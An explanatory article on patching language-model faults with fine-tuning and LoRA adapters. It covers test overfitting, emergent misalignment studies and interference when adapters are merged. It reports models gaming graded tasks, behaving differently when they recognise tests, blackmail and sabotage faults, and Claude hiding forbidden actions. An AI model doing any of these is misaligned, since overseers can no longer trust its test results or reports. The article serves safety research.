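A patch that gets a model to pass a test without fixing the underlying fault can leave the developer worse off, because the test becomes less likely to detect the fault. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be sound or to have a broad fault. Sound models pass the test 95% of the time, and faulty models pass 10% of the time, so a pass raises the chance that the model is sound from 50% to about 90%. If the developer trains on test-like cases until faulty models also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves that chance at 50%.

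The harm comes from how people act on the score. Suppose the hospital has seen a poor score, so it limits its assistant to 1,000 messages a month and has a pharmacist check each one. After the patch the score is nearly perfect, so the hospital stops the checks and allows 20,000. If one message in 1,000 is still dangerous, about 20 dangerous messages a month now reach patients, whereas before the patch there would have been about one a month for the pharmacist to catch.

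Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that they may then behave differently, and that scenarios which seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Even so, OpenAI found that models that scored better on one such test also tended to behave better in real use. A fixed test is therefore still useful for comparing models, as long as nobody trains on cases made to resemble it.

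Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge have a similar weakness. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Telling narrow faults from broad ones

Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on the reported cases is sensible for some narrow problems, such as a model's weakness to one specific jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safeguards). They advise against it for the blackmail fault because they regard the fault as a sign of a much broader failure.

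Before training anything, a developer can often tell a narrow fault from a broad one by changing the failing case one feature at a time. If a jailbreak works only with one odd string of characters, the fault is narrow. The blackmail fault looks broad because the model also failed in stories about sabotage and false accusations, which involve quite different actions.

Suppose the hospital's assistant gives in when a nurse wrongly insists that the maximum dose of talvoxine is 400 mg. The developer should try the same conversation with ten other drugs. If the assistant holds firm on all of them, a talvoxine patch is the right remedy. If it gives in to anyone who is insistent enough, that patch would end the complaints about talvoxine but leave the assistant agreeing with other dangerous mistakes. In that case, the training examples should cover disagreement in general, with replies that explain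 why the assistant can't simply accept the user's figure.

When testing a patch, the developer should vary the setting as well as the subject. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (September 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on many kinds of graded task but still refused ordinary requests for help with terrorism. The researchers could get it to comply with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible, which a tester who changed only the subject would have missed.

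The developer can also train a trial patch on blackmail stories alone and test the patched model on sabotage. If blackmail disappears and sabotage continues, the patch fixes only part of the fault. If the developer then adds the sabotage cases to the training data, it will need a new test.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence that training against benchmarks can also correct broad faults. AI agents developed fixes for ten faults, including deception and excessive agreement with users. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and in audits with long conversations. The agents used several benchmarks at once for each fault, which may be why the fixes carried over better than Anthropic's training on one family of dilemmas.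 The paper reports only the strongest methods from a search, so a developer's first attempt may do less well.

### When narrow training changes too much

The opposite error is a patch that changes far more than the developer intended. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area starts to behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

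At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*) found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 prompts, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

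Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly malicious, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, one model's first ideas for making money quickly were robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones. A hospital's patch trained on thousands of plausible but wrong doses might therefore make the model malicious on other topics, as well as teaching it the wrong doses. A few mistakes among a thousand good examples are much less worrying, since the effect depended on the share of wrong answers in the training data.

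To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each internal vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Each v is a direction, or feature, and each a measures how active it is. Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then added each direction to the vectors in the original GPT-4o to see whether it produced malicious answers:

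h′ = h + c · v

Here c sets how strongly a feature is added or subtracted. Ten features stood out, and the researchers named the strongest the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the badly trained models behave better.

These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. They also suggest why the damage spreads. GPT-4o may already have learned from its initial training text how a malicious character talks, and strengthening that character is one way to make bad advice more likely. The character then also appears in answers about other subjects.

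Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the malicious answers that the model gave after training on insecure code. The examples did not have to concern ethics. This is encouraging for patching, since 200 examples is a very small training set.

A quick reversal may only hide the damage. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes this problem with another remedy, inoculation prompting, which modifies the training data to suppress the unwanted behaviour. This reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but suitable prompts could bring much of it back. After a repair with harmless examples, the developer should therefore also test prompts that resemble the original bad training data.

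### Stopping training earlier

Emergent misalignment is less common than the early results suggested. In May 2026, Schreiber and Goldstein reported tests of 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and others on secure code for comparison. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, including one about what they would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship when trained on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting when trained on insecure code.

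The researchers trained each model twice with different random settings. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly worse than their comparison models both times. Three others did so once, and seven never did. Damage tended to increase with model size (correlation 0.67), so the low count is less reassuring for developers of the largest models.

The model learned most of the coding task before the researchers found significant misalignment. The table shows the last checkpoint in the 40-step training run at which they found none. The final column shows how much of the coding task the model had learned by then.

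| Training run that led to misalignment | Last safe step | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Early stopping had a larger drawback for Gekhman and colleagues, whose model then failed to learn most of the new facts. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

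Early stopping is a simple safeguard that works with any patch if the developer saves the adapter every few steps. But the safe step ranged from 8 to 36, so the developer has to test the general behaviour of each saved version to find it. Medical training was harder to make safe. Early stopping kept untruthful answers from spreading in 67% of cases, and the damage was harder to separate from the learning.

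Stopping early may not always remove the cause either. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 got worse by about as much as the version trained on secure code. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B, however, behaved much like the fully trained one, so at least that model already had damage that the ordinary test had not detected.

### What remains disputed

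Researchers still disagree about how common emergent misalignment is, partly because they measure it differently. Betley and colleagues' best-known rate, 20%, came from eight questions they selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) presents a more careful benchmark. It has 3,202 test items and scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. It compares each fine-tuned model with its original version and leaves out questions on the training data's subject. For 12 of the 13 training sets, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the test prompts can explain the effect.

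They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. The overall rate could therefore hide a serious change, for instance if a patch made the hospital's assistant more deceptive but less abusive. One weakness of the benchmark is that the researchers trained each of their eight models only once on each dataset. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models showed the effect in one run but not the other, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

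The finding that only 2 of 12 models were consistently affected also depends on the choice of test. Schreiber and Goldstein's main experiment used insecure code, which had caused less misalignment than bad advice in Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-4o. They also used sentence completions, and Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that response format strongly affects the measured rate of misalignment. The result is good evidence that many models resist this training, but other bad data might affect more models.

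Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona, as OpenAI's experiments suggest. Others point to the intent implied by the training examples, or to the training process itself. Each theory would lead to a different safeguard: monitoring the persona features, rewriting the examples to remove any implied bad intent, or training more gently. Domingues and colleagues note that the supporting studies used different models, data and training methods, so the results do not yet show which theory is correct.

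### How well alignment training generalises

Results on teaching models the reasons for good behaviour are mixed too. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment that trained models on documents explaining their intended values before showing them examples of good behaviour. Qwen3-32B's misbehaviour fell from 54% to 7% in stories where an AI faces shutdown. The researchers had not tested whether this gain would persist through reinforcement learning, but in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution did.

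OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs gave about the same scores on realistic chat and agent tests as training it on documents about badly behaved ones. OpenAI calls these results early and thinks other versions of the method might work better. The documents and models differed from Anthropic's, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other, but Anthropic's result may not transfer to other setups.

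In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey adds that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an assessment rather than a measurement, but the team investigates Claude's failures, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. It now puts more of its effort into finding the root causes of such behaviour and detecting misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning.

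## What happens when several patches are active at once?

Patches that are active together can weaken or distort one another. When researchers added four public adapters to one model, its score fell by 10 percentage points on a mathematics test and 18 on a programming test. Halving the adapters' strength restored most of the lost performance. However, a patch that corrects a dangerous fault may not work well enough at half strength. Nearly all the evidence comes from adapters that add skills or knowledge.

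### The arithmetic of stacking

The smallest possible adapter has rank one. It has a direction a that it responds to and a direction b that it adds to the layer's output. If two such patches are active in one layer, an incoming vector x changes the output by

b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x)

The dot product a·x measures how strongly x points along a. Suppose the first patch corrects the talvoxine dose, and a question about talvoxine produces x = a₁ = (1, 0). The first patch then adds b₁ in full. The second patch corrects some other fault and has a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). It happens to push the output in the opposite direction, with b₂ = −b₁. Since a₂·x = 0.6, the second patch adds −0.6b₁ and cancels 60% of the first patch. If a₂ were (0, 1), the dot product would be zero and the second patch would cancel nothing.

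The talvoxine patch has to raise the score of "40" relative to "400" by about 5.6 points to make "40" 99% probable. If the scores move in proportion to the layer's output, losing 60% of the correction leaves an increase of 2.2 points, and the probability of "40" falls to 78%. More than a fifth of the answers would be wrong again, even though the talvoxine patch itself hasn't changed.

Patches that change the model in the same direction can also cause problems. If b₂ = b₁, the total is 1.6b₁ and the model overshoots. Two patches that each make the assistant slightly more cautious could together make it refuse ordinary questions.

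For larger adapters, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, write the combined layer's output for an input h₁ from the first task as

W₁h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

W₁ is the base model's matrix with the first adapter added, so the last term is the unwanted part. It depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so two patches can interfere even when their weights look independent. In the example above, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1) are at right angles, but a Spanish question about talvoxine might produce x = (1, 0.5), and the second patch would then cancel half of the first one's effect.

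Zhang and Zhou could not make the unwanted term zero because the inputs to a real task tend to vary in every available direction, so they start training each adapter in the directions where the other tasks' inputs vary least. On eight language tasks, this raised the average score of a combined RoBERTa-large model from 70.0 to 76.6, while separately adapted models averaged 88.1. On T5-large, it closed less than a tenth of the gap between the combined model and separately adapted ones. Both models are old and small. The method needs sample inputs from the other tasks, which a developer patching its own model would have.

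### Collisions in later layers

Two patches can also interfere with each other in layers after the one where they act, even if their changes don't overlap. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1.5), so it outputs zero unless its inputs add up to more than 1.5. One patch raises u₁ from 0 to 1, and the other raises u₂ from 0 to 1. Neither patch activates the unit alone, but together they raise its output to 0.5, an effect that tests of each patch on its own would miss.

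A patch may also receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. If the talvoxine patch was trained in layer 20 of the unpatched model, a second patch in layer 5 changes the vectors that reach it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this activation drift in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*. They warn that it can occur even when two weight changes look nearly orthogonal (at right angles).

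Two experiments suggest that making adapters orthogonal is not enough to make them work well together. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained 30 adapters for the image generator SDXL, each for one object or other concept. To combine two adapters, they randomly assigned each number in a layer's output to one adapter and masked the other's contribution, which makes the two contributions exactly orthogonal. The control used random masks that could overlap. Five people then judged which images showed both concepts better. They preferred the orthogonal version to the control in only 52.7% of cases, and preferred a plain sum to the orthogonal version in 81.3%, mainly because masking made the images worse.

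In the other experiment, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, 2026) taught a language model, Qwen3-4B, twenty invented facts, using one adapter per fact and keeping every adapter active. Penalizing overlap between adapters reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the penalty, the model correctly answered 46.7% of the harder questions about earlier facts, compared with 44.4% without it, which is not a clear improvement. The overlap was tiny even without the penalty, so it probably caused little of the forgetting.

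### Ways of combining adapters

Within one layer, adding the adapters' outputs gives the same result as adding their weight changes and applying the total. Methods for combining adapters differ in what they do to the weight changes before adding them. The table uses the example of a single weight that three patches change by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.2.

| Method | What it does | Combined change | Assumption |
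|---|---|---|---|
| Summing | Adds all the changes | +0.5 | The patches rarely disturb each other |
| Task arithmetic at half strength | Adds the changes and multiplies by 0.5 | +0.25 | Weaker changes still work and do less damage |
| TIES | Removes small changes, then averages those with the dominant sign | +0.35 | Small changes and outvoted signs don't matter |
| DARE | Removes half the changes at random and doubles the rest | +0.4, if it removes the +0.3 | Each patch has many redundant changes |
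| Routing to the third patch | Uses only the patch chosen for this input | −0.2 | The software can tell which patch is needed |

The first four methods add nothing to the running time once the developer has folded the result into the model, but they can change what the patches do. Task arithmetic computes W₀ + λΣΔᵢ, where W₀ is the base model's matrix, Δᵢ is the change from patch i and λ is the strength, which the developer has to choose by testing. TIES can reverse part of a correction, as in the example, where it raises the weight by 0.35 although the third patch lowers it. On average, DARE gives the same result as summing, so it does little about patches that consistently conflict. The combined changes from TIES and DARE also generally don't fit into two thin matrices, so the developer can't store them as one small adapter.

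Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models. Of the six merging methods they tested, only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model on 16 benchmarks, and the gain was generally under 1%. TIES hardly changed the scores, but the researchers had set it to keep only the largest tenth of the weight changes and to apply those at a tenth of their strength.

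Routing keeps the adapters separate and chooses among them while the model runs, either once per request or separately for each token. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a method that reweights the adapters for each input, giving unrelated ones a weight near zero. Selecting adapters adds extra work, and all of them have to be available.

Choosing adapters token by token suits requests that need several of them, such as a question that asks for code to solve an equation. In *MoLoRA*, Shah and Wagle (2026) use a small two-layer network as the router. It scores every adapter using each token's vector, then adds a weighted sum of the outputs of the best few. For four adapters and vectors of 4,096 numbers, such a router has about 262,000 weights. Routing by token processes a 500-token text once, while a system that can use only one adapter per pass would have to process it four times to apply four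 adapters, or 2,000 tokens in all.

With four adapters for different kinds of reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen3-8B on all four benchmarks, by 2.1 to 14 points. The larger model had no adapters, so much of the gain may come from the training rather than the routing. Shah and Wagle train the router to use all the adapters about equally often. That would be the wrong goal for patches, since a correction to one drug's dose should almost never be active.

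Routing applies a patch at full strength to the cases it was made for and leaves it off elsewhere. But if the router doesn't classify "Is 300 mg too much?" as a question about talvoxine, the patch stays off and the fault returns in full.

### Four checked adapters in one model

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) measured how several of these methods affect a model's existing abilities. They used four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, made for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine. They checked that each adapter's settings file named exactly this base model and that its weight changes were not close to zero. Then they merged all four into the model and tested it on 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval) and 500 harder mathematics problems (MATH-500).

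| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Sum of four adapters | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Task arithmetic, strength 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| Task arithmetic, strength 0.3 | 67.5% | 59.8% | 17.4% |
| TIES, keeping half the changes | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE, keeping half the changes | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |
| MagMax (largest change to each weight) | 68.5% | 52.4% | 16.8% |

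Halving every change restored the GSM8K score but left HumanEval 6.7 points below the unpatched model. Part of that gap may be chance, since the standard error on HumanEval is about four points. Scaling the changes by 0.3 instead of 0.5 gave a better HumanEval score but a worse GSM8K score. DARE did about as badly as summing, as expected from its arithmetic.

The fall on GSM8K may come mostly from the adapters' separate side effects rather than from clashes between them. Tested alone, the mathematics adapter lowered the score by 4.7 points, the general language adapter by 5.3 and the programming adapter by 2.2, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These effects add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly what the summed model lost. If so, a developer can prevent much of the damage by limiting each patch's side effects, for example with a drift penalty.

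The results were less tidy for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. One adapter raised its GSM8K score by 2.9 points and another lowered it by 13.3, but adding the two adapters together lowered it by only 5.1. With both at half strength, the model scored within a point of the unpatched version, which removed the damage along with the first adapter's benefit.

Summing does not always do this much harm. Hitit and colleagues used task arithmetic with λ set to 1, which is a plain sum, and got small gains. Part of the difference may be that most of their benchmarks were multiple choice, whereas GSM8K and HumanEval require long answers that a single mistake can make wrong.

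A larger limitation for patching is that the four Llama adapters were not much use to begin with. Their largest gains on the tasks they were made for were 1.0 and 2.6 points, both small enough to be chance. So the experiment is good evidence that halving protects a model's existing abilities, but it doesn't show whether a useful correction survives halving.

### An adapter for the wrong base model

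Aharon and colleagues' first selection of adapters had produced a much worse result, a loss of 21.7 points on GSM8K. That selection included two adapters that failed the researchers' checks. One was a programming adapter whose changes were so small that it did nothing. A public site listed the other as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its settings file gave the earlier Llama 3 as its base model. An adapter's changes only make sense relative to the weights it was trained on, so this adapter's changes acted largely like noise on Llama 3.1.

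They repeated the experiment to find out which adapter was responsible. Summing the four checked adapters gave a loss of 9.2 points. Adding the empty adapter raised the loss to 9.6, and adding the wrong-base adapter instead raised it to 32.7. Anyone who had not checked the adapters would have blamed the method of combining them.

Another experiment used an orthogonal method, which removes from each new adapter any output that overlaps with the output of earlier ones. This raised the score for the checked set by 2 points, compared with 12 points from replacing the faulty adapters.

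The adapter made for a different base model was hard to detect from its behaviour, because on ten short prompts it changed the model's output about as much as legitimate adapters did. Comparing the base model named in its settings file with the model in use revealed the mismatch immediately, but this check relies on the settings file being correct.

Few public adapters passed both checks. Aharon and colleagues sampled 40 from search results for each of two models. Six passed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and none for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 had changes close to zero. Many of the mismatched adapters probably work well on the model they were made for, so the low pass rate measures the risk of choosing adapters from search results, not the share that are broken. A developer's own patches should pass easily if the developer records the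 exact base model for each one.

### Recycled and random adapters

Liu and colleagues studied 958 public adapters, with 100 examples for each of 62 tasks. They could use the examples to train a new adapter, to set the strength of each existing adapter, or both. The figures below are for their own method, except the equal average.

| Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unpatched | 46.7% |
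| 30 public adapters, averaged equally | 49.6% |
| 30 public adapters, tuned strengths | 65.2% |
| New adapter for the task | 65.7% |
| New adapter plus public adapters, tuned strengths | 67.5% |
| New adapter plus random adapters, tuned strengths | 67.2% |

The random adapters had the same spread of values as real ones but were untrained. They did almost as well because tuning gave the new adapter far more weight than any other, so what the others contained hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra adapters keep the model from fitting its 100 examples too closely. But standard ways of preventing this, such as randomly switching off parts of the adapter during training, gave smaller gains at best.

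The near-tie depends on including the new adapter. Without it, public adapters chosen for their scores on the task clearly beat those chosen at random, so some of them held useful knowledge. Liu and colleagues filtered out damaged files, but Aharon and colleagues point out that this filter would not catch an adapter made for a slightly different base model. Some of the 958 may have been useless for that reason.

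Old patches probably won't help correct a new fault unless they were made for closely related faults. If a combination does seem to help, a developer can test whether the contents of the old patches matter by replacing them with random adapters.

### Questions that need two patches

Suppose one patch teaches the assistant that Omar Reyes is the chief executive of Halden Foods, and another teaches it that he lives in Leeds. Each patch passes its own tests. A user then asks where the chief executive of Halden Foods lives. Answering requires both facts.

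Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a mathematical reason to expect failure. They analyse a simplified one-layer model in which each patch responds to the vector for its own question. The new question mentions Halden's chief executive and asks where someone lives, so it partly resembles the questions for both patches. Both respond in part, and the output is a mixture of "Omar Reyes" and "Leeds". Adding the patches' outputs together does not look up the first answer in the second patch. If other patches store where ten other people live, they also respond to the word "lives", and nothing singles out Leeds.

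A real model has many layers and could find Reyes in an early one and his home in a later one, so the proof doesn't settle the question. Chen and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 70 billion weights. One adapter learned who was married to whom, and another learned where the spouses lived. When asked where a person's spouse lived, the models were right less than 10% of the time, even when told to reason step by step.

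Adding worked examples to both adapters' training data raised accuracy to between 73.5% and 95.1%. The examples used invented people and showed the reasoning in two steps, first naming the spouse and then the place. Nearly all of the gain depended on showing the steps. When the examples used the same invented facts but gave only the final answers, accuracy was 1% to 12%. The examples had to be in both adapters' training data, but they didn't have to be about marriage. Examples about other relationships, such as parents and places of study, gave 43% to 92% accuracy.

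A similar mismatch may explain why adapters made a model worse at mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 68% of a set of hard word problems on its own, 34% with two averaged adapters trained on easier versions, and 27% when a router chose between them. The model normally uses Python code to solve problems, but the adapters were trained on solutions in plain prose and may have suppressed that skill.

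A later version of the work, *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (2026), extends it to programming and to questions about history and geography. It concludes that combining adapters can succeed when their training sets share a solution pattern. The developer of the Halden patches should therefore train them on worked examples that join two facts, and test them with questions that require facts from more than one patch. Putting both facts in the prompt may be simpler.

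### Corrections that need their full strength

Halving the talvoxine patch reduces its contribution from 5.6 points to 2.8 and lowers the probability of "40" from 99% to 86%. Software that always picks the most probable token will still give the right answer, but an assistant that samples at random will give the wrong dose about once in seven answers, up from about once in a hundred.

The usual way of scoring combinations can hide this. Tang and colleagues measure how much of a patch's effect remains:

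retention = (combined score − unpatched score) / (score with the patch alone − unpatched score)

The unpatched assistant is right 27% of the time, so the half-strength patch has a retention of (86 − 27)/(99 − 27), or 82%. That might be fine for an adapter that improves summaries, but if the patch fixes a dangerous fault, the developer should set a limit on the failure rate itself.

Weakening real adapters reduces their effect. When Liu and colleagues averaged a task's own adapter with the public ones, each at about a thirtieth of its strength, accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 65.7% for the task's own adapter alone. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that as an earlier safety repair method corrected more layers, the model gradually became safer but did worse at its task. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, safety adapters lost more from plain averaging than adapters for mathematics, programming,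 science or following instructions. These results are only illustrative, because they come from a simulator and pilot runs.

Safety patches can work together without weakening. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and trained LoRA patches for them over three rounds. On a separate set of jailbreaks, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 40.1% to 14.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 18.3% to 1.5%. MMLU scores dropped by less than a point for both models. This is some of the most relevant evidence for patching, because these adapters corrected real faults. But all three rounds taught the model to refuse, so their corrections probably reinforced each other. A patch for rude replies or a wrong dose might not combine with them as easily. The scores for knowledge, mathematics and programming also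 don't measure whether the models refused more harmless requests.

Task arithmetic can give each patch its own multiplier, so the developer could keep the talvoxine patch at 1 and halve the strength of an adapter that only improves the assistant's style. Unlike people who combine strangers' adapters, the developer also has the training examples for all its patches, so it can train one new adapter on all of them together, with a drift penalty. Training can then resolve conflicts between the corrections instead of leaving them to a formula. But the developer has to repeat every patch's tests, and can no longer withdraw one correction without training again.

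## How many patches can one model carry?

A developer can store hundreds of patches for one model, but merging as few as five adapters usually weakens them. The limit depends on how the model carries the patches. A developer can put many corrections in one adapter, merge several adapters, let software choose from a collection, or write corrections into the weights one after another. Researchers have merged up to 20 adapters, had software choose from a pool of 260, and written 20,000 edits in sequence. Almost all of these tests used skills or facts, so none shows how many fixes for different kinds of faults one model can carry.

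### What one adapter can store

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much a LoRA adapter can memorise. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of facts, or 50 to 1,000 facts if each takes 20 tokens. One set of facts paired invented names with phone numbers, and the model had to reproduce each number exactly. The other contained false statements that contradict what the model has learned, such as that Paris is in Italy.

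At each rank, the adapter recalled its facts well up to a certain load, and beyond that its performance fell sharply. Higher ranks could hold more, but not in proportion to their size. To compare them, the researchers calculated

efficiency = T_max / N

where T_max is the largest number of tokens an adapter could learn while staying above a chosen score, and N is its number of trainable weights. Efficiency peaked at a low rank, around 4, and then declined.

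These limits are partly due to the training recipe. Every adapter was trained for 1,500 steps with eight examples per step, so each fact in a larger set got fewer repetitions. Pletenev and colleagues got rank-1 adapters to learn 98% of 3,000 facts, and their patches damaged other answers long before the adapters reached capacity. A developer with a few dozen corrections is therefore more likely to see side effects than to exceed an adapter's capacity.

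The form of the training text also affects how much an adapter retains. Back and colleagues trained adapters on 15 recent research papers and had a language model grade their answers to 450 questions about the papers. For Llama, the average grade was 3.2 after training on the papers themselves and 5.9 after training on 40 questions and answers per paper. Adding summaries, rewritten versions and the original text raised the average to 6.8. Training on questions probably had an advantage because the test also consisted of questions.

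Splitting facts between adapters can increase the total number a model can hold. A single rank-32 adapter did poorly on a list of 64,000 tokens of phone numbers. Eight rank-4 adapters, which have the same number of weights in total, did much better when each learned an eighth of the list and the software always activated the right one. The comparison may favor the small adapters, because the published settings suggest that each was trained for the full 1,500 steps. It also assumes perfect selection, which real software doesn't achieve.

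### An estimate for patches that are active together

A simple calculation shows how interference might grow with the number of patches. Suppose n rank-one patches are active alongside the talvoxine patch. Each responds to a direction aᵢ and adds a vector bᵢ of length 1, the same length as the talvoxine correction. All the directions are random in a d-dimensional space.

A talvoxine question produces a vector x of length 1. The dot product of two random vectors of that length is typically about 1/√d, so each unrelated patch adds a vector of about that length. Because these vectors point in random directions, their squared lengths add up to n/d, and the combined disturbance has a length of about

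√(n/d)

For d = 4,096, this is 0.16 of one correction with 100 patches and 0.49 with 1,000. If the whole disturbance pointed directly against the talvoxine correction, the probability of "40" would fall from 99% to 98% with 100 patches and to 86% with 1,000. A random disturbance will rarely point that way, so the usual effect on this answer would be much smaller. However, the estimate covers only one layer and leaves out what later layers do with the altered vectors.

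Patches for related faults should interfere with each other more than unrelated ones because they respond to similar questions. Suppose 20 patches correct the doses of other drugs, and each has a dot product of 0.1 with a talvoxine question. If they push the output in random directions, the disturbance is √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, about as much as 800 unrelated patches would cause. If they all push in the same direction, for example towards a warning to consult a pharmacist, the disturbance is 20 × 0.1, or 2, twice the size of the talvoxine correction.

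Real patches also usually have a rank above one. A rank-16 patch responds to 16 directions in each matrix, so 256 such patches respond to 4,096 directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, any further patch must overlap with the existing ones.

### Results from merging adapters

Measured losses are much larger than this estimate. Back and colleagues used TIES to merge one to five of their research-paper adapters. They always merged exactly the adapters for the papers they would ask about, so the model had every adapter it needed, but its answers still got worse with each one added. In *HydraOpt* (2025), the best existing method for merging five adapters for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lowered average performance by 13.2%. HydraOpt's own method reduced the loss to 1.4%, but it needed about half as much storage as the separate adapters.

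For five random patches, the formula gives a disturbance of only about 3%, but real adapters change many layers, and their directions aren't random. Merging methods that average the adapters also weaken each one, which the formula leaves out.

In *Compress then Merge*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) merged 16 adapters for CLIP, the image model described earlier, each trained to classify a different set of pictures. They scored each result as a percentage of what the task's own adapter achieved. The unpatched model averaged 71.8%. Their method, which combined all 16 adapters into one of rank 16, reached 73.1%, compared with about 72.5% for the best competing method. Without the limit on rank, the best result was 78.0%.

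The table shows how much of the separate adapters' improvement remained, calculated from their published scores. The first eight tasks are the same in both rows.

| Adapters merged | Improvement kept in one rank-16 adapter | Improvement kept with no limit on rank |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26% | 39% |
| 16 | 5% | 22% |

The limit on rank matters because 16 adapters of rank 16 can have a combined rank of 256. The usual way of shrinking the combined change keeps only its strongest directions, so adapters with large weight changes crowd out those with small ones. A patch that corrects a single drug dose could disappear if the developer merged it with an adapter for medical writing that had much larger weight changes. A method from He et al. reduces the problem by evening out the sizes of the adapters' changes while choosing which directions to keep. A developer who folds the merged change into the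 model's weights avoids the limit.

Adapters that change fewer weights may be easier to merge. *Exploring Sparse Adapters for Scalable Merging of Parameter Efficient Experts* (2025) merged adapters for 20 tasks on the Phi-3 model. Adapters with a density setting of 0.5 did best on their own, but a setting of 0.1 was best for merging because denser adapters conflicted more often.

### Why long training and low rank make merging harder

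The adapter that works best alone may not be the best one to merge. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 adapters for eight image tasks and merged them at different points in training. The merged model's accuracy peaked at 65 to 67% after only 64 to 128 training steps. By step 2,048, the separate adapters had improved by about one percentage point, but the merged model had lost 5 to 6 points with three merging methods and more than 16 with TIES. Language adapters for T5-Base showed the same pattern.

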